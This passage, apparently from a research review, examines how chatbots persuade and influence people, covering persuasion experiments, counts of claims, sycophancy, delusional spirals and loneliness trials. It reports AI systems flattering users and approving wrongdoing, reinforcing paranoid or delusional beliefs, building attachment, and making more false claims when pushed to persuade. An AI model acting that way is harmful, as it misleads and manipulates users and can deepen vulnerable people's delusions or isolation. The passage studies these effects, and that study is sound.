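People may also tell a chatbot things that are far more useful to a manipulator than their opinions. An advertiser might work out from a man's browsing that he gambles, but he might tell a chatbot that he bets after arguments with his brother, that they argued an hour ago, and that he has hidden the debt from his wife. A betting company could use these details, which no demographic database would contain, to do him a lot of harm.

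None of the trials above measured this. Hackenburg and colleagues' scoring model comes closest to a system that uses whatever information it has to persuade, but it had people's politics and demographics, not their secrets. *Sensed but Not Told* examines a persuader that adapts to physiological signals, which people can give off unintentionally. Such signals might show that the man is agitated, but not that he has been arguing with his brother.

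Akbulut and colleagues measured how much people reveal. Personal disclosures increased from one session to the next in every group, and increased faster when the model remembered earlier sessions. On average, people made 3.34 disclosures to the model with memory and 3.04 to the control model, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). When asked how much they had revealed, the groups gave similar answers, so people may tell a model with memory slightly more without realising it. But the count included opinions and ordinary facts as well as painful experiences, and the model did not use these disclosures against them.

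The small average effects of personalisation don't settle the matter either. An average gain of 0.43 points could mean that everybody moved by about half a point, or that one person in fifty moved by 21.5 points and the rest did not move at all. The second pattern is less likely to appear in studies of political opinions, because few people have a hidden weakness that bears on an issue such as transport policy. It is more likely to appear in studies of gambling, debt or loneliness, but deliberately exploiting people's problems in an experiment would be unethical.

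Researchers could study the same mechanism by using it to help people. Smokers who want to quit could spend a week telling a chatbot when and why they smoke. The chatbot would then encourage them to go the next weekend without a cigarette, using what they had confided with half of them and only general advice with the rest. If using these personal details helped many more people succeed, there would be good reason to think it could also help someone sell cigarettes.

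## Rebuttal and the amount of argument

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that human reasoning evolved for exchanging arguments, not for solitary thought. Their theory explains why talking to people should persuade them better than lecturing them. People are lazy when they produce reasons for their own views but fairly demanding when they judge someone else's. In a discussion, a speaker can open with a weak argument, hear what is wrong with it and try a better one. The listener may accept the third argument after dismissing the first because the speaker has by then answered the listener's important objections.

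On this theory, a leaflet is limited to its opening argument. Altay and Lakhlifi's *Are science festivals a good place to discuss heated topics?* reports results that fit this theory, from small-group discussions about vaccines and genetically modified (GM) food at two French festivals. Opinions of GM food became much more favourable, and very few of the 175 volunteers became more opposed to it. But nobody at the festivals read the same arguments on paper, so the arguments alone may explain the change.

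### A chatbot against a list

In *Scaling up interactive argumentation by providing counterarguments with a chatbot*, Altay, Schwartz and colleagues, including Mercier (2022), made the missing comparison. One group read a short neutral text about GM organisms, and a second read that scientists agree they are safe. A third read a list of common objections, each with a rebuttal. The fourth got the rebuttals from a chatbot and could choose which objections it answered.

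The statement about scientific agreement improved attitudes a little. The rebuttals improved them much more, and people who started out most hostile changed most. But Altay and colleagues found no evidence that the chatbot persuaded people more than the list did.

People did use the chatbot as the theory predicts. Brand and Stafford (2022) report in *Using dialogues to increase positive attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines* that, for three of the four arguments offered, the best predictor of whether people chose an argument was how negative their view on that point had been. Choosing arguments this way had no detectable benefit over reading the full list. People spent longer on the list, though, and time spent helped to explain the change in attitudes, so the chatbot may have done about as well with less reading.

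The result suggests that rebuttal can matter a lot even if interaction doesn't. A printed list can provide the rebuttal if it contains the reader's objection, and for GM food a few objections probably cover most people.

However, the chatbot only offered a menu of prepared answers, so participants could not type an objection and get a reply to it. The experiment therefore tested whether it helps to let people choose which rebuttals to read. This is a much weaker type of interactivity than Rafaeli's, where replies build on the earlier exchange.

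Brand and Stafford tested the effect of choice more strictly. In May 2021 they recruited 716 British adults who were against COVID-19 vaccines or neutral about them. Each person read four question-and-answer dialogues of 200 to 500 words from a set of 20. Half chose their four and half got a random selection, so both groups read about the same amount. The number who said they would refuse the vaccine fell from 194 to 167 among those who chose, and from 189 to 150 among those who didn't. The drop was slightly smaller among those who chose, although the difference could easily be chance. They estimated that choice might have raised the odds of becoming more willing to be vaccinated by about 15 per cent at most.

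An earlier French study found that a COVID-19 chatbot did better than a control text of only 90 words. Brand and Stafford's result suggests that the chatbot did better because it gave people more to read. However, their random dialogues still addressed common worries. A random selection would do much worse on a subject where most answers were irrelevant to most readers.

A rebuttal can work even when it is addressed to someone other than the reader. In one of the experiments in *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism*, people read an invented social media discussion containing misinformation about GM food. Those who also saw another user rebut it had more favourable attitudes afterwards than those who saw no rebuttal (d = 0.65, interval 0.51 to 0.79). Part of this benefit came from undoing the effect of the misinformation they had read minutes earlier.

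Prepared lists suit conspiracy theories less well. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) suggested that earlier corrections had failed because the counterevidence was not compelling or tailored enough. In the study, 2,190 believers each discussed their own theory with GPT-4 Turbo, and belief fell by about 20 per cent. The model could answer each believer's own evidence, but it could also produce far more argument than a leaflet, and the amount of argument is a serious rival explanation for the fall.

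### An AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* contains the best evidence on the amount of argument. Between October 2025 and May 2026, the researchers ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which AI models and people tried to persuade 6,923 British participants. In the first three, participants rated one of ten policy proposals on the usual 0–100 scale before and after a text chat. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was human. A control group talked with an AI about a non-political topic.

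The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey participants to 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The researchers let the debaters choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of preparation and offered prizes of up to £1,000. They also recruited 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 19 professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

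| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The lead given for the coached debaters compares them with the AI models in the same experiment, which did slightly better than the average across experiments. During eight hours of coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI, saw how far each of their old conversations had moved the other person, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only about 1 point, which could be due to chance.

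In the same experiment, the researchers constrained one version of the AI to reply more slowly and write shorter messages. Debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the normal AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The constrained AI averaged 55 words and waited about 92 seconds before each reply.

The models followed word limits only loosely, so the researchers matched the AI's message length to the debaters' by resetting the limit every day. The new limit was (E − pM) ÷ (1 − p), where E is the debaters' average length, M is the AI's average so far and p is the share of the data already collected. For example, if the debaters averaged 51 words and the AI had averaged 60 over the first half of the data, the new limit would be 42. This matched the lengths on average, but a single message could still be well over or under.

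Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The constrained AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the normal one.

### Why this points to volume

If the AI won because it answered people turn by turn, a version that answered them just as often should have kept most of its lead. The normal AI's conversations averaged 6.5 turns and the constrained AI's averaged 6.4, but the amount of argument fell from about 37 checkable claims per conversation to about 12.

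Participants' ratings fit this explanation. When the AI was constrained, ratings of its arguments and of how much participants had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood by the AI fell by only 6 or 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words.

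UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes a similar imbalance in another experiment, where GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from a human persuader. The humans were better at asking questions, which should help if persuasion depends on learning what someone's objection is. GPT-4 also agreed with people more often and gave more practical help, such as naming vegan brands, so volume was not its only advantage.

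The volume explanation has limits even in the debater experiments. Constraining the AI cut its claims by about two-thirds but its effect by only about three-tenths, and it still moved people by nearly 10 points. The remaining effect could come from the 12 claims it still made or from its replies to what people said. Testing this would have required another group that read the same claims in a single text. Turn-taking doesn't explain the AI's lead over humans, who also took turns, but it may still have contributed to the AI's effect.

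The tie between the constrained AI and the debaters is also hard to explain if persuasiveness depends only on the number of claims. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to the debaters' conversations, an increase of 54 per cent, which implies that coached debaters made between four and five. The constrained AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive. Perhaps the debaters chose their claims more carefully, or persuaded people partly by other means. When the researchers adjusted for the number of claims and included the constrained AI, humans were an estimated 1.4 points more persuasive than AI, with an interval from −0.1 to 3.0.

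The researchers also changed length and delay together, so their results don't show how much of the 4.2-point loss came from each. A 90-second wait gives people time to lose interest or think of objections. The delay may also explain why ratings of how human the AI seemed rose by 7.5 points. Separating the two effects would require testing short replies sent at once and long replies sent after a delay.

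### The conflict with Costello's shorter replies

Costello and colleagues' later experiment on conspiracy beliefs did have a version with short, immediate replies. Halving the AI's words did not make it detectably less persuasive, as we would expect if volume is what persuades people.

The results may differ because the delay caused much of the loss in the debater experiment, or because "short" meant different things. Costello and colleagues' brief AI still wrote 588 words per conversation, while the constrained AI wrote only about 350 (55 words per turn over 6.4 turns). If each extra claim adds less than the one before, cutting a very large amount of argument to a large amount may weaken the effect only a little, and a deeper cut may weaken it more.

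Rebuttal may matter more for conspiracy theories, and the amount of argument more for policy. A belief that the government staged an attack may rest on two or three pieces of evidence, and once the AI has answered those, further argument adds little. Support for a housing policy can draw on many separate considerations, so there is always more to add. No experiment has compared the two subjects under the same limits on length and speed.

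The two explanations may also overlap. The researchers behind the debater experiments list three reasons why the number of claims might matter. Each claim could add a little, people could treat a long list as a sign of a strong case, or a longer list could be more likely to include the argument that a particular person is receptive to. If the last reason is right, an AI that makes 37 claims doesn't need to know the person's objection, because it will probably answer it by accident, as Altay and colleagues' list did.

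### More claims, less accuracy

Earlier political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues had already suggested that information made AI persuasive. The researchers randomly gave models one of eight instructions. The most effective, to concentrate on facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. At that rate, making 25 fewer claims should have reduced the constrained AI's effect by 7.5 points, but the reduction was only 4.2. This is more evidence that extra claims add less when there are already many.

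Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect across all of Hackenburg and colleagues' conditions. However, information-based instructions may not work equally well everywhere. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models from four companies on 19,145 people and report a result that conflicts with the finding that such instructions make models more persuasive.

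Telling a model to use more facts also made its claims less accurate. Under this instruction, 62 per cent of the claims by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under the other instructions. The accuracy of GPT-4.5 fell from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 per cent in another. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI combining all the most persuasive settings would make about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30 per cent would be inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one for the average AI in their experiments.

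The false claims may be a side effect of making so many claims rather than a cause of persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. But the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether false claims persuade. In the debater experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

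People were also very poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. This weakens the hope that objections protect people in conversation, because someone can raise a good objection, get a confident false answer and drop the objection.

### Giving money

People can change their opinion on a survey without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* measured donations. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate any or all of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 by 21.3 pence.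 The AI persuaded more people to donate than the canvassers did, and its donors gave larger amounts.

It's unclear whether volume explains this result too. The researchers told Claude to explain what a donation would achieve, and they ran no constrained version. Participants rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques the researchers asked about. The largest gap was in helping people plan how they would act, which a persuader can do without many facts. The researchers also cite earlier work in which information-heavy conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action, so the claims that change opinions may not be what gets people to act. Giving up part of an unexpected pound is also much easier than donating one's own money every month.

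### When people argue back

Conversation lets people object, and putting an objection into words may help them keep their view. How often they object may depend on who they think they are talking to. In the experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed their partner was an AI and others believed it was another participant, but in both cases a language model wrote the replies and argued against the person's initial view. Those who believed their partner was an AI argued less and were persuaded more.

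Tomaino explains this by what people believe about AI. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, and many thought that it could not really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed. They saw little point in trying to change it. The same model wrote the replies in both groups, so better arguments can't explain the difference. But the experiments directly varied only what people believed about their partner, not how much they argued, so it is harder to be sure that arguing less made them easier to persuade.

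Tomaino's explanation is that people give in to an AI because they see no point in arguing with it. If so, that would explain why an AI persuades them more than a human does, but not why it would persuade them more than a text, since they don't expect to change a text's position either.

Other experiments found no benefit from the AI label. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes one in which conspiracy beliefs fell by about 12 points whether or not the researchers presented the AI as human. The comparison is weakened because only 45 per cent of participants told they were talking to an expert said afterwards that the speaker was human. However, the result was the same among those who believed it. Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT change your mind* reports that it made no clear difference whether people thought they were talking to ChatGPT, a human expert or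 a layperson. *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs*, based on 554 people, concludes that chatbots reduce such beliefs despite being perceived as AI.

Differences in topic may explain some of this disagreement. No fact settles when it is best to exercise, so whether a person changes their mind may depend on whether they bother to defend their preference. A conspiracy believer is shown specific evidence, which may be equally persuasive whoever presents it. For now, it looks like the AI label may affect persuasion on some topics but isn't a general source of AI's persuasive power.

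Arguing back may not help much if the AI argues harder in response. MIT Sloan describes a study in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group questioned a language model's answers to a business problem, as careful users should. The more they challenged it, the harder it defended its original answer, producing more argument with each objection.

### Whose counterarguments work better

People might change their minds more if they have to come up with the opposing arguments themselves. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, tested this with 527 Americans. Some defended their own view on a political issue, such as postal voting, while GPT-5.1 supplied the counterarguments. Others had to argue against their own view while GPT-5.1 defended it. A comparison group of 58 wrote essays for or against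 their own view without AI.

People who defended their own view against the AI's counterarguments initially moved further towards the other side than people who argued against their own view (d = 0.20) or wrote an essay defending it (d = 0.43). Similarly, *Depolarization Through Conversations With AI* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) found that chatbots that opposed people's most polarised opinions made those opinions less extreme.

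The essay writers saw no counterarguments, so the AI group's lead over them may come from the new arguments rather than the conversation.

It was also not a fair test of arguments that people produce for themselves, because those who argued against their own view also had to read an articulate AI defending it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this discouraged them from reconsidering. Compared with people who wrote the equivalent essay alone, they reported less understanding of the other side's perspective during the task (d = 0.53). About 17 per cent of them did not argue the assigned side at all.

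The one sign of a delayed benefit came two weeks later, when people who had argued against their own view scored slightly higher on a general measure of seeing things from other people's perspectives. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people may remember their own arguments longer than the AI's. The finding was exploratory, though. About a third of participants did not return, and the comparison with essay writers relied on only ten of them.

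### Answering objections or crowding them out

The normal AI in the debater experiments made 37 claims over 6.5 turns, or between five and six per reply. A person can object to one or two of them before the next reply adds about five more. The AI may persuade people because it answers their objections, or because they never get the chance to think of any.

Some of the results fit both explanations. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent ended up supporting it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent in the groups that talked with humans. Opponents have the most objections, so this looks like successful rebuttal, but it could also mean that they gave up. The AI's lead over humans was larger among people who knew little about the issue, which could be because they had more to learn or because they had fewer counterarguments ready.

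The researchers suggest that long, fast messages may have left people less opportunity to evaluate and dispute what they read. Psychologists have found that opinions people form without much scrutiny tend to fade sooner, yet the AI's effects faded no faster than the human persuaders'. This is some evidence against the researchers' suggestion, but the comparison is imprecise because so little of the humans' effect was left when the effects were measured later.

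A better test would use an AI that sends long replies with a delay between them. People would get all 37 claims, but they would have a minute and a half after each reply to think of objections before the next one arrived. If the AI remained as persuasive as before, the information would probably be responsible, and a well-made pamphlet with the same claims might do nearly as well. If the AI became much less persuasive, its speed would be part of what had made it persuasive. A pamphlet could not reproduce that effect, because its readers can stop at any sentence and argue with it for as long as they like.

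## Agreement, trust and long conversations

A chatbot can influence people even when nobody is trying to change their minds, by strengthening a belief they already hold. Language models are prone to this because of sycophancy, their tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

Persuasion experiments can easily miss this kind of influence. In Costello and colleagues' study, the AI only argued against people's conspiracy theories, so the results don't show what would have happened if it had agreed.

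### How agreement can build on itself

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his colleagues went quiet when he walked into the kitchen, and asks whether they were talking about him. The chatbot replies that his instincts are probably right and that a sudden silence often means people have something to hide. The next day he writes that his colleagues are hiding something and that his manager has cancelled a meeting. The chatbot now treats the secret as fact and explains how the cancelled meeting fits in. By the end of the week he is asking how to prove that they are plotting to get him fired.

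Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, call this bidirectional belief amplification. The chatbot's agreement strengthens the man's belief. Because a language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, his stronger belief then shapes the chatbot's replies. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that context from earlier exchanges often makes models more sycophantic.

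A fixed text can start this process but can't keep it going. A book about workplace bullying might convince the man that his colleagues are hostile, but when his manager cancels a meeting, he has to fit that into the book's account himself. A recommendation feed could keep showing him videos about hostile workplaces, but none of them would be about his manager.

A loyal friend or an online forum can also keep the process going. But a friend may get tired of the subject, or may know the colleagues and like them. Dohnány et al. point out that chatbots often fail to push back where a person would, and that a user who dislikes a chatbot's answers can give it new instructions or start a new conversation.

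Repeated agreement can quickly make a person more confident. Suppose the man initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a plot, and assumes that the chatbot would agree with a true suspicion 80 per cent of the time and with a false one 40 per cent of the time. On those assumptions, he should double his odds each time it agrees. After five agreements they have gone from 1:9 to 32:9, a probability of 78 per cent. But if the chatbot agrees with everyone, its agreement is not evidence, and he should still be at 10 per cent. He would be unlikely to make this mistake with a book, because reading the same page five times doesn't feel like getting five opinions.

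The man in this example is wrong about how the chatbot works. PPC Land describes a formal model by Chandra and colleagues in which sycophantic chatbots can lead even ideally rational simulated users into false beliefs, and warning the users does not solve the problem. The model shows that the loop doesn't require a gullible person, but it doesn't measure how often this happens to real people.

Rebuttal interrupts the loop by giving people a reason to doubt what they said. In the experiment in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people had less trust in a chatbot that opposed their views than in the other chatbots, but it changed their opinions more. People who had talked with a chatbot that reinforced their views expressed more agreement with their partner in a later discussion. The opposing chatbot had more influence if we measure influence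 only by how far opinions shift, but people may be more likely to return to the one that agrees with them.

### Experiments on agreeable advice

The best evidence that agreement affects people's judgement comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done. Some cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum's readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong, the models still approved of what the poster had done 51 per cent of the time.

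Overall, the models approved 49 per cent more often than people did, which appears to be a difference in percentage points. On general requests for advice, human advisers approved 39 per cent of the time and the models about 48 points more. These rates count only answers that clearly approved or disapproved. The typical model gave such answers to 885 of the 3,027 general requests, so the rates leave out most of its answers.

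Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments comparing a sycophantic AI with a disapproving one. In two of them, people imagined being in someone else's dispute and read a single reply. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own in an eight-turn chat. The table shows the difference sycophancy made on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Format | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
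|---|---|---|---|
| 804 people | One reply, in a warm or neutral style | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| 801 people | One reply, supposedly from an AI or a person | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| 800 people | Live chat about their own conflict | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The single replies had larger effects than the conversations, which shows that sycophancy can affect judgement without any back-and-forth. Conversation doesn't necessarily weaken the effect, though, because people probably have firmer opinions about their own conflicts than about a stranger's. The single replies were still tailored to a particular story, which a leaflet can't be unless its author knows what the reader has done.

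The experiments can't show how much of the difference came from the approval. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they told one model in the live chat to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Without a neutral group, we can't tell whether the first model made people more self-righteous or the second made them more apologetic. A neutral group would be hard to create because people often took neutral replies as approval.

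The effect extended beyond ratings to what people wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received disapproval, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received approval. Participants also rated the sycophantic replies as better and said they were more likely to use that AI again.

PsyPost describes a series of experiments in which conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's political attitudes more extreme. Two of the experiments had more than 1,000 participants each.

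None of these experiments tested the loop, because they were short and the sycophantic AI agreed from the start. To test it, researchers would have to compare agreement that follows a person's belief as it changes with agreement that stays fixed on the original belief. People could discuss a harmless idea, such as a plan for a small business, with an AI every day for two weeks. Half would get praise for the latest version of the plan, and the other half equally warm praise for the version they described on the first day. If the loop matters, the first group should become more overconfident than the second.

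### Trusting a conversational manner

People may also trust a chatbot because of the way it talks. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar asked 477 people to try a new AI health assistant by sending it one question from a list. The assistant gave each person a false answer, worded more conversationally for some than for others. One of the false claims was that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy.

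People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar suggest that people are normally sceptical of machines because they believe machines lack human intuition, and that a conversational reply weakens this belief. Each person sent only one question, so the experiment tested a conversational style, not interactivity in Rafaeli's sense. A printed page in the same style might have some of the same effect, although it would not answer a question the reader had just asked.

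The researchers also tested ways of restoring people's scepticism. Some participants saw a small warning icon, some had to click a button to check the answer, some could choose whether to click, and some had no way to check. Trust fell only among people who clicked. The result is clearer for the compulsory button, because people who choose to check an answer may already doubt it.

This seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' finding that a warm style did not make sycophantic advice more effective, but the two experiments measured different things. Liao and Sundar asked whether people believed what the AI said about health, while Cheng and colleagues asked what people thought of their own behaviour. People may need to trust a source to accept a strange claim about cancer, but not to accept that they were right. In Cheng and colleagues' second experiment, people trusted the reply less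 when they thought an AI had written it, but the reply affected their judgement just as much.

People can recognise flattery when researchers ask about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as far more sycophantic than others (d = 2.32). But participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the sycophantic AI as fair or objective. People seeking advice on, say, whether to apologise may not consider whether the AI agrees with everybody.

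### Delusions and chatbots

The most detailed evidence on long conversations comes from people who became deluded while using chatbots. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained the chats of 19 users who, by their own or their families' account, had suffered psychological harm. Many of the users came from a support group. A language model labeled the 391,562 messages, from 4,761 conversations, using 28 categories. Its labels matched those of human raters almost as well as the raters' labels matched one another.

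Some of the logs closely resemble the loop. One person started out writing fiction with the chatbot and ended up believing it was a sentient version of one of the characters. Another asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into new conversations and kept revising it. The chatbot told this user that the message had produced "emergent behavior". Starting a new conversation might have broken the loop, but the user brought the belief into each one.

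The chatbots described the users or their ideas as highly significant in 37.5 per cent of their messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, a chatbot was about seven times as likely as usual to express it too within the next three messages.

Moore and colleagues found some form of sycophancy in more than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages. That figure overstates how much the chatbots flattered users, because it includes summaries of what the user had said. These appeared in 36.3 per cent of messages, and good counsellors give them too. The study also had no comparison group of ordinary users, whose chatbots may have been just as sycophantic.

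Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Romantic messages may keep people talking, but people who are already attached to a chatbot probably send more of them and talk for longer. The logs record who said what and in which order, but they can't show whether these people would have become deluded without a chatbot, or how many other users had similar conversations and were fine.

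Dohnány and colleagues compare such cases to *folie à deux*, in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. They tested this idea by simulating 300 conversations about a worrying event at work. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a person with some degree of paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six personas. Over ten turns, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. This shows that the model's replies can become more paranoid in response to a conversation, but no humans took part, so it is not evidence that people respond the same way.

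*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that the comparison is more figurative than accurate, because in the classic cases a person with psychosis passes a delusion on to someone without psychosis, and a chatbot doesn't have psychosis. This is a good objection to the name, but the loop only requires the chatbot to agree with the user and elaborate on the belief. The paper's more serious objection is that nobody knows what most of the people in the reported cases were suffering from. According to *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), many had earlier mental health conditions.

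People have also long built delusions around whatever technology was available. Moore and colleagues cite a 1919 account of patients who believed in an "influencing machine" with invisible wires connected to their beds. Others have believed that books, radio or television contained secret messages for them. If people who develop delusions while using chatbots would have become ill anyway, the technology may have changed only what their delusions were about.

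But a radio doesn't answer, so a man who thinks the newsreader is talking to him has to work out the hidden meaning himself, and the next bulletin may not fit it. A chatbot can tell him he is right and help him work out the details. This is a good reason to expect chatbots to make some delusions firmer or longer-lasting, which would be harmful even if the same people would have become ill without chatbots.

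Individual cases can't show whether more people are becoming deluded because of chatbots. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health. To know whether chatbots create new cases, researchers would need to check whether psychosis has increased more in groups that took up chatbots early than in similar groups that did not.

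### Weeks of use

Most users never develop delusions, but regular conversations might affect them less dramatically. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to nine groups for four weeks, one for each combination of mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and conversation type (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They found that neither mode nor conversation type significantly affected loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

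People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it. But they may have used it more because they were lonely, and the random assignment can't rule this out because the researchers did not assign how long people talked. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether having one is better or worse than not having one. Average use was low, at 5.32 minutes a day according to the first version of the paper.

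In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI of their choice for 28 days, while the rest carried on as usual. There were 12,365 participants, all French adults, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. Compared with the control group, those who talked with an AI became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed. They also ate alone more often and spent less time with friends and family.

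Because people were assigned to the groups at random, existing differences between heavy and light users can't explain this result. Which part of the conversations did the harm is less clear. Fréget told Osmonbekov that talking to an AI may reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, which would fit the affirmation loop. But thinking about personal problems every day might make people feel worse even without a reply. A third group that wrote about the same things in a diary would have tested this.

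Osmonbekov also mentions a positive result from a pilot programme in New York, in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked with a chatbot and reported less loneliness. People who join such a programme when they are especially lonely may become less lonely anyway, but a chatbot could also help someone who has few other people to talk to.

A year-long survey suggests that loneliness and chatbot use may each increase the other. PsyPost reports that the survey included 2,149 adults in four countries, of whom 979 completed all four rounds. According to *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, people who increased their social use of chatbots were later lonelier on a single-question measure. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but increased use did not predict feeling less connected. The order of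 events is some evidence about cause, but something else, such as a divorce, could lead to both loneliness and chatbot use.

### Attachment

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's behaviour can make people attached to it. The researchers altered the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make it more or less relationship-seeking. At the higher settings, it expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed a personal interest in the user. Over four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

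At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Even so, people who had talked with the relationship-seeking versions were 6 points sadder when the conversations ended and about 6 points more interested in future AI companionship. In a separate trial with 1,506 people, a single conversation had no detectable effect on that interest a month later. This suggests that repeated contact has effects that one-off persuasion experiments can't detect.

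The relationship-seeking versions did not improve people's emotional or social health compared with the colder ones. For emotional health, the estimate rules out a difference of more than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. As in Fang and colleagues' trial, everyone used an AI, so the results don't show whether either version was better or worse for people than using no AI.

Kirk and colleagues also report that 23 per cent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern they compare to addiction. About 68 per cent of participants came to want the AI more and 41 per cent came to like it less, so 28 per cent would show both changes by chance if the two were unrelated. The 23 per cent figure is therefore less alarming than it sounds. The comparison between versions of the AI is better evidence, because about one more person developed the pattern for every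 23 who talked with a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one.

Television viewers can also grow attached to presenters, and Kirk and colleagues did not compare their AI with a static medium. But an agreeable chatbot, unlike a presenter, can advise users about their own lives, so it may compete with their friends and family.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues found signs of this in five studies with 3,075 people (*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 2026). After three weeks with a sycophantic AI, users were nearly as likely to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. If these effects continue for months, they could make the affirmation loop harder to escape, because friends and family are often the ones who tell people they are wrong.

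### Whether newer models agree less

Developers know about sycophancy and have tried to reduce it, so some of this evidence may be out of date. Cheng and colleagues tested their 11 models between March and August 2025. In Moore and colleagues' logs, 81 per cent of the chats were with GPT-4o and only 12 per cent with the newer GPT-5. GPT-5 was still sycophantic, but there were too few chats to tell whether it was less sycophantic than GPT-4o. Kirk and colleagues found that models became more relationship-seeking between 2023 and 2025, by about one point a year on a ten-point scale.

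Short tests may also make a new model look safer than it is, because safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on. *DelusionEval* (2026) argues that researchers need to test models on long, realistic conversations with vulnerable people.

Companies also have a commercial reason to keep their models agreeable. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose between response styles, most chose the sycophantic AI because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. But this preference may not last. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the colder versions became more engaging over the month, so a company that made its chatbot less agreeable might lose fewer users than a short test would predict.

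## Conversations with people at risk of suicide

Researchers can see the effect of a celebrity's suicide in national statistics, but the effects of private conversations are too spread out to show up there. The longest record of conversations about suicide comes from people talking to other people on internet forums, in private messages and on crisis lines.

### Online forums

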